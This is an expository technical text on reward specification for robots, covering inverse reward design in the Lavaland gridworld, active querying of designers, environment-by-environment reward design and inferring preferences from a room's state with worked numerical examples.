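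Hadfield-Menell sees a lesson in the need for a reference. If a designer wants the robot to act differently when it doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case". The robot can't infer this fallback behaviour from the posterior, because the fallback is for situations where the posterior is uninformative.

### One worst case per route or one per step

The calculations so far used a single worst candidate for each whole route. The robot can instead take the minimum separately at each step, so that a different candidate can supply the worst value for each cell.

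Suppose a test map has two unfamiliar terrains, lava and ice, and the robot has sampled two candidate reward functions. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other reverses these values. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both candidates, so a robot that takes the minimum over whole-route totals finds no penalty. Taking the minimum at each step and adding the results gives the same route −20. If lava and ice are in fact both terrible, only the step-by-step minimum protects the robot, even though neither candidate penalizes both terrains.

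This matters more as the number of unfamiliar things grows. With ten new kinds of terrain, each equally likely to be good or bad, only about one draw in 1,000 will have all ten as bad, but each kind will be bad in about half of the draws. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was why the step-by-step version worked better with their approximate inference and finite samples. That version is also easier to compute, because each cell gets one fixed pessimistic reward and the robot can plan as in any other MDP. A minimum over whole routes can't be split into rewards for single cells, so it needs a different method based on linear programming. The drawback of the step-by-step version is that the robot guards against a combination of preferences that perhaps nobody has.

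Before the main experiment, the team ran an internal comparison that tested each of these two kinds of minimum with each of the three references, on a side-effect task and a reward-hacking task. The kind of minimum made the biggest difference, and the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. The reference also mattered, and the training behaviour did best. The team attributed this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which had the same terrain apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a route that looked like one from training. They expected the best choice to vary from case to case. A robot that moved from a park to a warehouse might find nothing that resembled its training, and its behaviour would then be hard to predict.

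In the lava example, the winning combination sets the value of dirt to zero, because the robot crossed dirt in training, and the value of lava to −9, its worst value relative to dirt. Counting only the terrain on the way to the target, the short route scores −9 and the long route scores 0, with or without w4.

### The Lavaland maps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their testbed Lavaland. In the story behind it, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, taking dirt paths rather than grass where possible. She imagines it in places with dirt and grass, and doesn't think of lava. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell told a version in which a company sells its robot in all 50 American states, including Hawaii, where there is lava.

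The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps had the same ratio of dirt to grass but included lava, with 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. A random process generated the layouts and favoured maps in which neighbouring cells matched, so the terrain tended to form patches. It also penalised maps that strayed from the target proportions, which kept the amount of lava similar across test maps.

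The robot in Lavaland knows exactly where each move will take it, but it is uncertain about the reward for entering lava. Filan pointed out that if the robot didn't know whether an unfamiliar cell would destroy it or carry it to the gold, it would be uncertain about the dynamics, which IRD doesn't address. He suggested imagining that the robot can drive through lava unharmed, but that people will want to touch it afterwards and will burn their hands. Hadfield-Menell accepted this version.

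The experiment compared a literal agent with two IRD robots, one for each approximation to the normalising constant. Both IRD robots used risk-averse planning. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched any lava. Two of the four conditions gave the robot convenient features.

In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, as in the worked example, where the posterior leaves the weight on lava uncertain and the cautious planner avoids lava.

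The reward-hacking condition gave the robot two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps the first registered lava as the target and the second registered it as grass. According to the dissertation, the proxy reward uses only the first sensor, so an agent that follows the proxy literally heads for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target.

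Suppose the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2. The sensors never disagreed in training, so under IRD a reward that uses only the first sensor, one that uses only the second, and one that weights them equally all fit the proxy equally well. A lava cell is worth +1, −0.2 and +0.4 under these rewards, respectively, while a real target is worth +1 under all three. The risk-averse robot therefore treats lava as worth −0.2 and goes to the target on which both sensors agree. Caution is less necessary in this condition than in the other, because even the average value of lava, +0.4, is well below that of a real target.

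Both conditions assume that the robot can already detect lava, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is quite unrealistic. A designer who never thought of lava is unlikely to have built a lava detector. Even in the side-effect condition, the robot has a concept of lava and only lacks information about how bad it is.

### Lava without a lava detector

In the two harder conditions, the robot couldn't see the type of terrain. Instead, each cell gave it 50 numbers drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depended on the terrain. The robot had never encountered readings from lava. The designer had in mind the same rewards for target, dirt and grass as on the six-cell map, but needed to turn them into a reward that the robot could compute from its readings.

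In the raw-observation condition, she collected 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains (dirt, grass and targets) and fitted a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the 50 numbers closest to the reward she intended. The fitted reward works well on those terrains, but its value on lava is arbitrary, and if that value is high, the literal agent will go there.

The IRD robot has no feature called "lava", so its uncertainty is about the weights on combinations of readings. Suppose a robot has only two readings, one that separates dirt from grass and one that stays near 0 on all familiar terrain but jumps to 5 on lava. The weight on the second reading has hardly any effect in training, so the posterior leaves it almost as uncertain as the prior did. When the robot meets a cell where that reading is 5, the candidate rewards give it very different values, and the cautious planner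 goes round it. With 50 readings, the same thing happens for any combination of readings that hardly varied across the familiar terrains. The posterior gives rewards that penalise lava's readings about the same probability as the reward the designer wrote.

In the classifier condition, the designer trained a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned her three rewards to those labels. Many engineers would build it this way. But the classifier has no label for "none of these", so it must label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and a single lava cell labelled as a target is enough to attract an agent that takes the rewards literally. If a map had five lava cells and the classifier labelled each of them at random, it would label at least one as a target 87 percent of the time.

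### What happened in the runs

The IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the improvement substantial and say the robots reliably avoided lava in the two conditions with convenient features. The results on raw observations were much the same. The classifier condition was far harder for every method, including the literal agent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published these results as a bar chart, without a table. Its scale goes up to 0.4 for the conditions with convenient features and 0.8 for the others, which suggests that in the worst case robots touched lava in well over half of their runs. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what the error bars stood for. The published paper doesn't explain them or give the number of runs, so it is difficult to judge how precise the comparison is.

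The classifier made the task harder for both IRD and the literal agent, but for different reasons. The designer's reward depended on labels, which change abruptly when a reading crosses a boundary, while IRD searched for a reward that was a smooth weighted sum of the 50 raw readings. IRD first had to find a sum that led to roughly the same behaviour as the labels, then estimate how uncertain to be about it. With the regression, the designer's reward was already a weighted sum of the readings, so the first step was easy. The classifier condition is probably more typical outside Lavaland, because people usually write rewards in terms of categories that another program has identified.

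The literal agent did no inference and took no precautions, so comparing it with the IRD robots can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment had no robot that ran IRD and then maximised expected reward, although the argument about averages suggests that such a robot would often have crossed the lava. It also had no robot that just avoided anything it hadn't seen in training. On these maps, that rule might have done just as well in the side-effect condition, where lava was the only new thing and was always bad.

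On other maps, a robot using IRD would behave differently from one that only avoids novelty. Suppose the training map had lava in a far corner, where no reward the designer was at all likely to write would have sent the robot. A robot that avoids only what is new would treat lava as familiar and drive over it. An IRD robot would stay as uncertain about lava as before, because the lava hadn't affected the designer's choice of reward. Unfortunately, Lavaland doesn't include a case like this, which would have tested the part of the theory that sets IRD apart.

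The evaluation also somewhat favored the planner, because the team picked the combination of minimum and reference that performed best on the side-effect and reward-hacking encodings, then reported results for those same two conditions. The raw-observation and classifier conditions are a fairer test in this respect, because the team did not use them to choose the combination.

No human designer took part. The researchers drew the proxy at random in the first two conditions and always started from the same three values in the other two. Another reviewer thought the "simple toy MDPs" were suitable as illustrations, but wanted to see the method on a real problem with a human-written reward.

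### The pot of gold

The share of runs that touch lava measures only safety, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. The paper doesn't report how often the robots reached the target or how long they took, so the chart can't show how much caution slowed them or kept them from the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a risk-averse robot avoids lava because it doesn't know what lava is worth, not because lava is bad. It would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason if the training environment had contained no gold. In the worked example, going round the lava saves 6 points if w2 is true and gives up 9 if w3 is true, and the robot goes round in both cases.

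How much caution hinders a robot depends on how often unfamiliar things are dangerous. On a map where one cell in twenty is new and all the new cells are lava, caution adds a few steps to the route. In a real house, nearly everything is new in some respect, even the carpet pattern, and most of it is harmless. A robot that avoided everything it was unsure of might have no routes left. Its reference point would then determine what it did, which could be nothing.

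Later experiments in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* found a drawback of this kind. The cautious planner consistently took routes whose value was more certain than that of an ordinary planner's routes. But the cautious planner kept to very safe routes that earned much less reward while the true reward was still uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that risk aversion "can work sometimes" but that much work remains on how best to use the posterior. A robot that has run IRD can identify terrain whose reward differs across the candidate reward functions, and it can do something more useful with that information than avoid the terrain. The researchers expected the key to be asking the designer follow-up questions, such as whether the thing in the robot's path was lava or gold.

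## Asking the designer for more evidence

A designer's reward function shows which behaviour she likes best in the training environment, but IRD can infer very little from it about how she would rank the other behaviours. The robot needs that ranking wherever her favourite isn't available, so it has to ask her about options she would never choose on her own.

Mindermann and colleagues built active inverse reward design (active IRD) on this observation. The designer answers a series of queries instead of writing a whole reward function at once. Each query is a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. After each answer, the robot updates its posterior with the IRD formula.

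### The overnight flight

In their ticket-buying example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. These three training flights fit the story:

| Price | Layover | Overnight | True cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| $7 | no | yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $8 | yes | no | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Her finished proxy leaves out overnight travel and picks the $7 flight, which is the best of the three for her. But that flight would also be best for someone who didn't mind flying overnight, or who would pay anything up to $6 to avoid it.

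Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice minds overnight flights by $3 or doesn't mind them at all. Suppose also that β is 1 and that she could have written three proxies, one leading to each flight. She would write the one that leads to the $7 flight with probability 0.94 if she minds and 0.98 if she doesn't. After seeing that proxy, the robot lowers its probability that she minds from 0.50 to 0.49.

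Active IRD then offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One counts only the price and picks the $6 flight. The other also adds $3 for flying overnight and picks the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she prefers the $8 one because its total cost to her is 13, compared with 14 for the $6 one. If she didn't mind overnight flights, she would prefer the $6 flight, whose total would be 11 compared with 13. Her answer therefore raises the probability that she minds overnight flights to 0.85. The query works because it leaves out the flight she would choose whether or not she minds them.

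The difference grows quickly with the number of options. A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of ten reward functions gives one of ten possible answers. If she compares them two at a time, she can reveal her whole ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million.

### Choosing what to ask

Active IRD chooses the query with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty about her answer if the robot knew her true reward

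Both terms are entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. The first is small when the robot can already predict her answer. The second discounts questions whose answers would be unpredictable even if the robot knew her preferences, such as a choice between two flights she likes equally. With the two candidates above equally likely, the query about the $6 and $8 flights is worth 0.30 bits, while asking her to choose among all three flights is worth about 0.02. If β were 10, the two-flight query would be worth almost one bit, the amount needed to identify the right candidate with certainty.

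Searching for the best query can take a lot of computation. A pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues build the set one function at a time, always adding the one that raises the information gain most, which takes at most 500 evaluations. The normalising constant now has only as many terms as the query has options. They also do all the planning before the first question, so the designer doesn't have to wait.

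Two reward functions that differ in many weights can lead to behaviours that are hard to compare. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also tried *feature queries*, in which the system fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the remaining one, two or three. They imagine her moving a slider and watching the behaviour change. The fixed weights matter as much as the free ones. In the flight example, for instance, setting the layover weight to zero reveals the trade-off between price and overnight travel.

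### Twenty questions in a grid

The main test was a 10 by 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, some "hot" and some "cold". The robot was supposed to approach the hot objects and avoid the cold ones, but it didn't know which were which. Its features were its distances from the objects. The robot considered a million candidate reward functions and made 20 queries about a single training environment. Mindermann and colleagues then measured its regret, the reward it lost by not knowing the true reward function, in 100 new environments. They ran the same test on a flight-shopping task with 100 flights and 20 features.

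Even randomly chosen small queries overtook full IRD after as few as five questions. This comparison used only 10,000 candidates because full IRD was too slow with more. Larger queries did better on the first question, when the robot still had to learn what the best behaviour was. Actively chosen queries did much better than random ones, and the one-at-a-time method matched a search over 10,000 random queries.

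In another test, the true reward was a weighted sum of the features plus hundreds of terms that each depended on two features together. The simulated designer still set only weights for individual features, but the robot inferred the more complicated reward from her answers, because the inference uses only the behaviour that each option produces. A choice between two behaviours is evidence about any reward function that can score them, however simple the functions in the query were. But when the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was a plain weighted sum, it became confident but did badly in new environments.

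All the designer's answers were simulated with the same Boltzmann formula and the same β that the inference used, so the mistakes were exactly the kind the robot's model predicted. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to test real designers next, partly to find out whether people really are more accurate with small sets.

They also admit that active IRD can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava. On a map without lava, no reward function in any query can send the robot through it. Candidate reward functions that differ only in the weight they give lava therefore predict the same answer to every query, so the information gain about that weight is zero. A feature query doesn't help, since moving the lava slider changes nothing on the screen. A real designer might see the word "lava" next to the slider and realise what she had forgotten, but the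 model doesn't account for that, and someone would already have had to include lava in the list of features.

### One reward for each environment

More training environments would cover more features but make the reward harder to write, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room can break it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and had the robot combine them.

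The combination multiplies the IRD likelihoods. If the designer's choice in each environment depends only on her true reward and that environment, then

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

The numbers in the separate rewards don't have to agree. Suppose the robot must cross either four cells of dirt or three of grass on one map, and the designer writes dirt −1 and grass −3. On another map it must cross either two cells of grass or five of gravel, and she writes grass −1 and gravel −2. Her two weights for grass conflict, but the robot learns only that she prefers the dirt on the first map and the grass on the second. The weights dirt −1, grass −3 and gravel −2 fit both preferences.

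Ratner and colleagues tested this with participants recruited online. In one study, 30 people used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid maps, either one map at a time or all together. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, setting the weights separately took 51.4 percent less time on average than setting them jointly and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated the separate method 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. In the grid study, the average rating was 5.49 for separate design and 2.35 for joint design.

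Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues also ran IRD on the rewards people had written for all the environments together. This reduced regret, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies.

In follow-up studies in the grid, which used five kinds of terrain in total, the method had a clear advantage when each map contained three or four of them. With two, the problem was easy with or without the method, and with all five, the designer had to think about every weight at once even on a single map. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. A map on which many different rewards produce the right path is quick to design for but reveals little about the true reward.

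The participants had an easier job than real designers do. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take and asked them to reproduce it, so they didn't have to decide what good behaviour would be or notice that something was missing. The method also doesn't help with lava unless one of the maps contains it, and somebody still has to choose the maps.

### Letting the system propose the environment

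In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the system choose the environments in which the designer tests her reward. In practice, an engineer writes a reward, eventually comes across a situation where it fails, revises it and carries on, sometimes until after the robot is in use. Their system tries to find the failures earlier. It treats each version of the reward as evidence about the true one, as IRD does, then searches a large collection of environments for the one where the designer's next revision would be most informative. She looks at what the robot would do there and revises the reward, either for all the environments so far or, following Ratner and colleagues, for the new one alone.

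Asking the designer for more evidence can solve the absent-feature problem, as the lava example shows. The three remaining candidates are equally likely and differ only in how they score lava, so another reward designed for a map without lava would add no information. The test map has a short route through lava and a long one over dirt. The candidate that penalises lava favours the long route, and the other two favour the short one. A reliable designer's reward for this map would provide about 0.92 bits of information, so the system would propose the map. A cautious planner avoids lava because of this same uncertainty, but here the designer can resolve the uncertainty before the robot is in use.

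He and Dragan tested the system on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway while avoiding two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The system had about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones to choose from. For each proposal, it sampled 64 of them and compared them under 500 candidate rewards, which required solving 32,000 planning problems and took about four minutes.

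With simulated designers, this led to lower regret than proposing random arrangements or those with the most obstacles close to the car. The most useful situations often didn't look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other cars. He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The researchers had no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations such as collisions and driving off the road. The system's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. In some of the situations the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the rules, for example when it only just avoided a collision, so a search for rule violations would have missed them.

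The system can only propose lava if lava is somewhere in its collection. He and Dragan say in a footnote that the method works best when the collection includes everything the robot will meet in use, and that otherwise the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their own test didn't go beyond this limit, since the environments they held back had the same cars and cones, only closer together. So the designer no longer has to remember lava when she writes the reward, but somebody has to include it when building the collection. That can be easier, because nobody has to imagine everything in the collection. He and Dragan suggest using recordings of several million miles of driving, which would contain plenty of things no engineer would have listed.

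The reward also needs a feature that can represent lava. If the designer sees the robot drive into lava and has no weight for it, she can add a feature, and the system then reinterprets all her earlier rewards with that feature included. But the calculation wrongly treats each earlier reward as a choice among functions that could already have used the new feature. If one of the earlier maps had lava on it, the robot would count the missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind lava, although she had no way to penalize lava at the time.

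### More recent ways of asking

Several later methods also start from a reward someone has written and involve asking questions about it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train an agent on the current reward and ask whether its behaviour is better than that of a reference policy, which can be quite poor. If the answer contradicts the written reward, the correction mostly lowers the score of the worse behaviour rather than raising the score of the better one, since reward hacking usually involves behaviour that scores too high. One test was a gridworld in which a robot should water tomatoes but can make them all look watered by going to the sprinkler. With simulated answers, the method outperformed every alternative in three of four environments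 after two rounds of corrections. Unlike IRD, it doesn't assume that the written reward works well in training. But its questions cover only behaviour in the training environment, so they can't address lava that is absent from it.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) have the robot ask the designer about the environment where it will work. The robot uses the written reward and the designer's beliefs about the environment to work out which states no optimal plan would visit. She may want it to avoid any of these states, so it looks for a plan that avoids them all. If there isn't one, it asks her whether it needs to avoid particular states. This handles some forgotten hazards well. For example, if the designer thinks the robot can never reach a lava cell, no optimal plan in her version of the map goes there, so the robot stays away from it or asks. On grids of up to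 12 by 12 cells, the robot needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the map. However, the method requires the robot to know what the designer believes about the environment.

In the same experiments, a version of IRD that asked no questions violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average. This is weak evidence against IRD itself, because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the posterior and planned with a single reward built from the lists of states. They also argue that a single true reward may not exist. In their example, a designer is wrong about which of two switches leads to safety, so any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the wrong one. But this holds only if she attaches the reward to the switches. A reward for ending up in the safe state would work whichever switch led there.

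Questions to the designer don't have to involve an environment. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models propose a short list of features from a description of the task and of what the agent can observe. Their method, EARS, then makes up totals for these features and asks which of two imagined outcomes is better. In a pandemic, it might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. A question about three cells of lava would not need a map with lava on it, as long as lava was on the list and the robot could detect it. When a language model answered the questions from a realistic written description of the goal, EARS usually produced better rewards than asking a model to write the reward directly. In one insulin-dosing task, the correlation with the true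 ranking of outcomes was 0.85 for EARS and 0.27 for direct prompting, but EARS did worse on one of the two traffic goals. The tests that used the true reward to answer the questions took 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, far more than most designers would be willing to answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people can judge imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested how a robot should ask people for more evidence, using a robot arm that learns from demonstrations rather than from a written reward. Twelve participants gave it further demonstrations after it had told them which feature it was unsure about, after it had shown them its current behaviour, or with no guidance. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward on average, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got slightly worse with the other two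 methods, so seeing the robot's current behaviour was no more useful than no guidance. Part of the gain may come from the analysis, which relied on the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature in that condition but not in the other two. The robot also always named the right feature, from a list that the researchers had given it.

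## Inferring preferences from the state of a room

The methods so far all need someone to write a reward function or answer questions about one. Shah and colleagues looked instead at the state of a room when a robot arrives. This evidence requires no extra work from anyone, because the people who live there have already arranged the room to suit themselves.

A vase stands between the robot and the purple door. If Alice had wanted it broken, she would have broken it. If she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over on one of her walks across the room. But it is intact, so she probably prefers it that way. By the same reasoning, the basket of apples shows that Alice evidently wants apples picked, which gives the robot something to do.

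The effort that went into a room's current state is evidence of what people want. Lindner and Shah's blog post *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) asks the reader to imagine walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Most people would immediately move more carefully, although they have probably never been in that situation and evolution can't have prepared them for it. They can tell that someone worked hard on the cards and wouldn't have done so without caring about the result. But dust settles on a vase whatever Alice wants, so a dusty vase is very weak evidence of whether she likes dust.

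This also helps explain why doing nothing is often a sensible default for a robot. If people have already arranged a room as they like it, most changes will make it worse.

### One state and many possible pasts

Shah and colleagues call the formal problem *inverse reinforcement learning from a single state*. Alice acts in an MDP for T steps before the robot arrives, starting in state s₋T and ending in state s₀. The robot observes s₀ and starts acting from there. It knows the dynamics, the features, T, and either s₋T or a probability distribution over her possible starting states. It doesn't know the weights w in her reward function, and it didn't see anything she did.

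Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational at every step. The value of an action, Q, includes what she can expect to earn later:

Q(state, action) = w·f(state) + average of V(next state)

V(state) = ln(sum over actions of e^Q(state, action))

P(action | state) = e^(Q − V)

Here f(state) lists the features of a state, such as the number of broken vases. V makes the probabilities of her actions add up to one, as Z(w) did for the designer's proxies in IRD. V takes much less computation than Z(w) because it covers only the few actions available in one state, rather than every reward function somebody could have written. The robot computes V for the last step first, then for each earlier step in turn.

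The formula has no separate β for how reliably Alice chooses, so the size of the weights reflects both her reliability and how much she cares. A weight of −2 on broken vases could mean that she minds them a little and chooses reliably, or that she minds them a lot and often chooses badly.

The probability of a complete past is the probability of its first state, multiplied at every step by the probability of Alice's action and the probability of its result. Ordinary IRL would stop there, because it sees the path. RLSP sees only where the path ended, so it adds up every past that could have ended there:

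P(s₀ | w) = sum of P(past | w) over all pasts that end in s₀

It then looks for the weights that make this probability highest, taking account of a prior if there is one.

### Five trips past a vase

A simplified room shows how much evidence an intact vase gives about Alice's preferences. Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two paths, one of which breaks the vase. She treats each trip as a separate choice. If the paths are equally long, the vase survives one trip with probability 0.5 when the weight on a broken vase is 0, and with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, when the weight is −2. Raising these probabilities to the fifth power gives the middle row of the table. The other rows change only the length of the path that breaks the vase.

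| Cost of the breaking path, compared with the safe one | Vase survives five trips, weight 0 | Vase survives five trips, weight −2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 less | 0.00002 | 0.031 | 1,300 |
| the same | 0.031 | 0.53 | 17 |
| 10 more | 0.9998 | 0.99997 | 1.0002 |

When the paths are equal, an intact vase is 17 times as probable if Alice minds breaking it as if she doesn't. A robot that initially considered the two weights equally likely would be 94 percent sure that she minds. Each further trip multiplies the ratio by 1.76, so after twenty trips it is about 83,000.

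When the breaking path is a shortcut, Alice has to go out of her way to spare the vase, so its survival is far stronger evidence that she cares about it. When the breaking path earns 10 less reward, she would hardly ever take it, whether or not she cared about the vase. The vase then almost always survives under both weights, and the robot learns almost nothing. One of Shah and colleagues' test rooms has a vase that Alice would have to go out of her way to break.

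The intact vase shows that Alice minds breaking it, but not how much. A weight of −20 explains its survival better than −2, and −200 better still, so without a prior the best-fitting weight goes to minus infinity. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, which keeps the weights closer to zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the best weight in the equal-path room is −1.18 after five trips and −2.13 after twenty. If the path that breaks the vase carries an extra penalty of 10, the best weight is −0.0002.

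The robot can roughly estimate how much Alice values an apple because she sometimes picked one and sometimes didn't. It can't do the same for a vase she has never broken, because it has seen only one of the two choices. Suppose that picking an apple and carrying it to the basket takes Alice 3 points of effort, that she has had five chances to do it, and that the robot finds two apples in the basket. If apples are worth nothing to her, the probability of exactly two is 0.02. If each is worth 3 points, it is 0.31. If each is worth 6, it falls to 0.001, because she would have picked more. The best fit is 2.6, which is finite even without a prior.

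RLSP returns a single set of weights, whereas IRD keeps the whole posterior. This matters most for the vase that Alice never had reason to go near. A posterior would show that her preference about that vase is still unknown, and a cautious planner could then avoid it, as the Lavaland robots avoided lava. With a single estimate near zero, a planner can't tell whether her preference is unknown or she doesn't care. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the posterior, and suggested using it for risk-averse planning or for deciding what to ask Alice. They dropped it after early tests because it was slower and noisier. In those tests, they had averaged the samples into one estimate anyway.

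### Which way to move the weights

A real room has too many features for the robot to try every combination of weights. RLSP starts from a guess and improves it by gradient ascent. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction that makes the observed state more probable, and how steeply the probability rises. Shah and colleagues show that it is a weighted sum:

gradient of ln P(s₀ | w) = sum over pasts of P(past | s₀, w) × gradient of ln P(past | w)

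Pasts that end in some other state have a probability of zero given s₀, so they drop out. The rest count in proportion to how probable they are under the current guess. The last factor is the gradient the robot would use if it had watched Alice follow that particular past. It comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, a relative of the maximum-entropy method that IRD borrowed for one of its approximations. When every action has a certain result, it is simple:

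gradient for one past = feature counts of that past − feature counts expected from the same start under w

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the research paper behind the blog post, describes each update as a move towards "what the human must have done", simulated backward, and away from what she would do under the current guess, simulated forward. The two differ because only the backward simulation has to end with the room as the robot found it.

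In an example with more than one possible past, Alice can take any of four equally long paths. Two break the vase and two don't, and in each pair one path crosses a carpet and the other crosses bare floor. Five trips allow 1,024 different pasts, of which 32 leave the vase intact. With all weights at zero, every past is equally probable. The 32 pasts that leave the vase intact contain no breakages and an average of 2.5 carpet crossings. Across all 1,024 pasts, Alice takes a vase-breaking path 2.5 times and crosses the carpet 2.5 times on average. Subtracting the second set of averages from the first gives −2.5 for broken vases and 0 for carpet. The first step therefore makes the robot averse to breaking vases and leaves its carpet weight at zero. This is correct because the room would look the same whether or not Alice liked carpets.

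But this depends on the layout. If the only two paths were a safe one with carpet and one without carpet that broke a vase, all five trips must have crossed the carpet. The gradient would then be −2.5 for broken vases and +2.5 for carpet, and the robot would infer that Alice likes carpet, even though she may not.

When outcomes depend on chance, the exact gradient needs a correction. Suppose Alice takes a path on which the vase breaks one time in ten, and this time it survives. She chose only the risk, so the robot shouldn't treat the survival as something she brought about. At each step, the correction adds the features she could have expected after her action and subtracts those expected from the state that actually followed. IRL with many demonstrations can do without the correction because chance outcomes average out. Shah and colleagues had only one state to learn from and derived the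 exact version. Lindner and colleagues later left the correction out because it is zero on average and takes a lot of computation.

### Adding up the pasts one step at a time

The sum over pasts looks hopeless. With five actions to choose from and 20 steps, Alice could have acted in about 95 trillion ways. But many of these pasts pass through the same state at the same time, and from then on the robot can treat them as one. It only needs to know how probable each state was after each step:

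P(next state) = sum over states and actions of P(state) × P(action | state) × P(next state | state, action)

Starting from s₋T and applying this rule T times gives P(s₀ | w) without listing a single complete past.

The gradient needs one more running total for each state, which Shah and colleagues call G. It starts at zero and follows a similar rule:

G(next state) = sum over states and actions of P(next state | state, action) × P(action | state) × [P(state) × g + G(state)]

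The new quantity, g, is what one step adds to the gradient. It equals the features of the current state, plus the features expected after the chosen action, minus the features expected before Alice chose. After the last step, the gradient is G(s₀) divided by P(s₀).

The calculation for the room with two equal paths is small enough to do by hand. With the weight on broken vases at zero, Alice is expected to take the vase-breaking path half the time, so each safe trip adds 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Later trips don't affect g here because they are separate choices.

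| Trips so far | P(vase intact) | G | G divided by P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.1875 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.125 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | −0.0781 | −2.5 |

The second trip's G, for instance, is P = 0.5 times g = −0.5, plus the previous G of −0.25, all multiplied by 0.5, the chance that Alice takes the safe path again. The last row gives the same −2.5 as before.

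On a full grid, the robot first works backwards through time to compute how Alice would act under the current weights and which features she could expect from each state. It then works forwards to compute P and G, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. A room with 25 cells and one vase has 50 states, so with 20 steps and five actions, each running total has 5,000 terms. The length of the past is no longer the obstacle, but the number of states still is, since ten breakable vases in the same room would make 25,600 states.

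The full method also penalizes damage differently from the five-trip example. RLSP assigns a reward to every state, so a broken vase counts against Alice at each step while it stays broken. Because she also plans ahead, a fairly small weight can be enough to make her careful early on.

### Where the information comes from

A robot can infer a lot from one look at a room, but most of the information comes from the dynamics, which it knew before it arrived. In the five-trip example, suppose the robot sees the same room, with two equal paths and an intact vase, but what it knows about vases varies. If a broken vase stays broken, the intact vase favours the weight −2 over 0 by a factor of 17. If vases mended themselves between trips, an intact one would be evidence about the last trip only, and the factor would be 1.76. If vases couldn't break at all, the factor would be 1.

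Irreversible events are useful because they let a single state provide evidence about a long period. If a fragile object is still intact, nobody has broken it on any of the occasions when they could have. This fits the claim in Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, that the setting is particularly well suited to inferring what a robot should not change, which people also tend to leave out of a reward function.

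The inference from the basket of apples also relies on dynamics. Apples fall to the ground, so someone must have put them in the basket. If the basket were under a low branch, where apples might fall into it, it would be much weaker evidence that someone had collected them. Shah and colleagues note that without knowing the dynamics, it is hard to tell whether a person produced a given feature of the room.

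A robot can't learn the dynamics from the same single state. It would need to learn them elsewhere, such as from someone else's vase, which is possible in principle because how vases break doesn't depend on what Alice wants. This is an advantage over asking the designer to list her preferences, although it makes the inference depend on the robot having its facts right.

The inference also depends on the features used to define the reward. If the reward could be any function of the state, it could give 1 to the exact state the robot found and 0 to every other state. That reward would explain the room very well but be useless for anything else. Lindner and colleagues give this as their reason for not letting the method invent its own features from the gradient. A reward based on the number of broken vases has to treat all states with a broken vase alike in that respect, so what the robot learns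 in one state carries over to others.

### How people read a room

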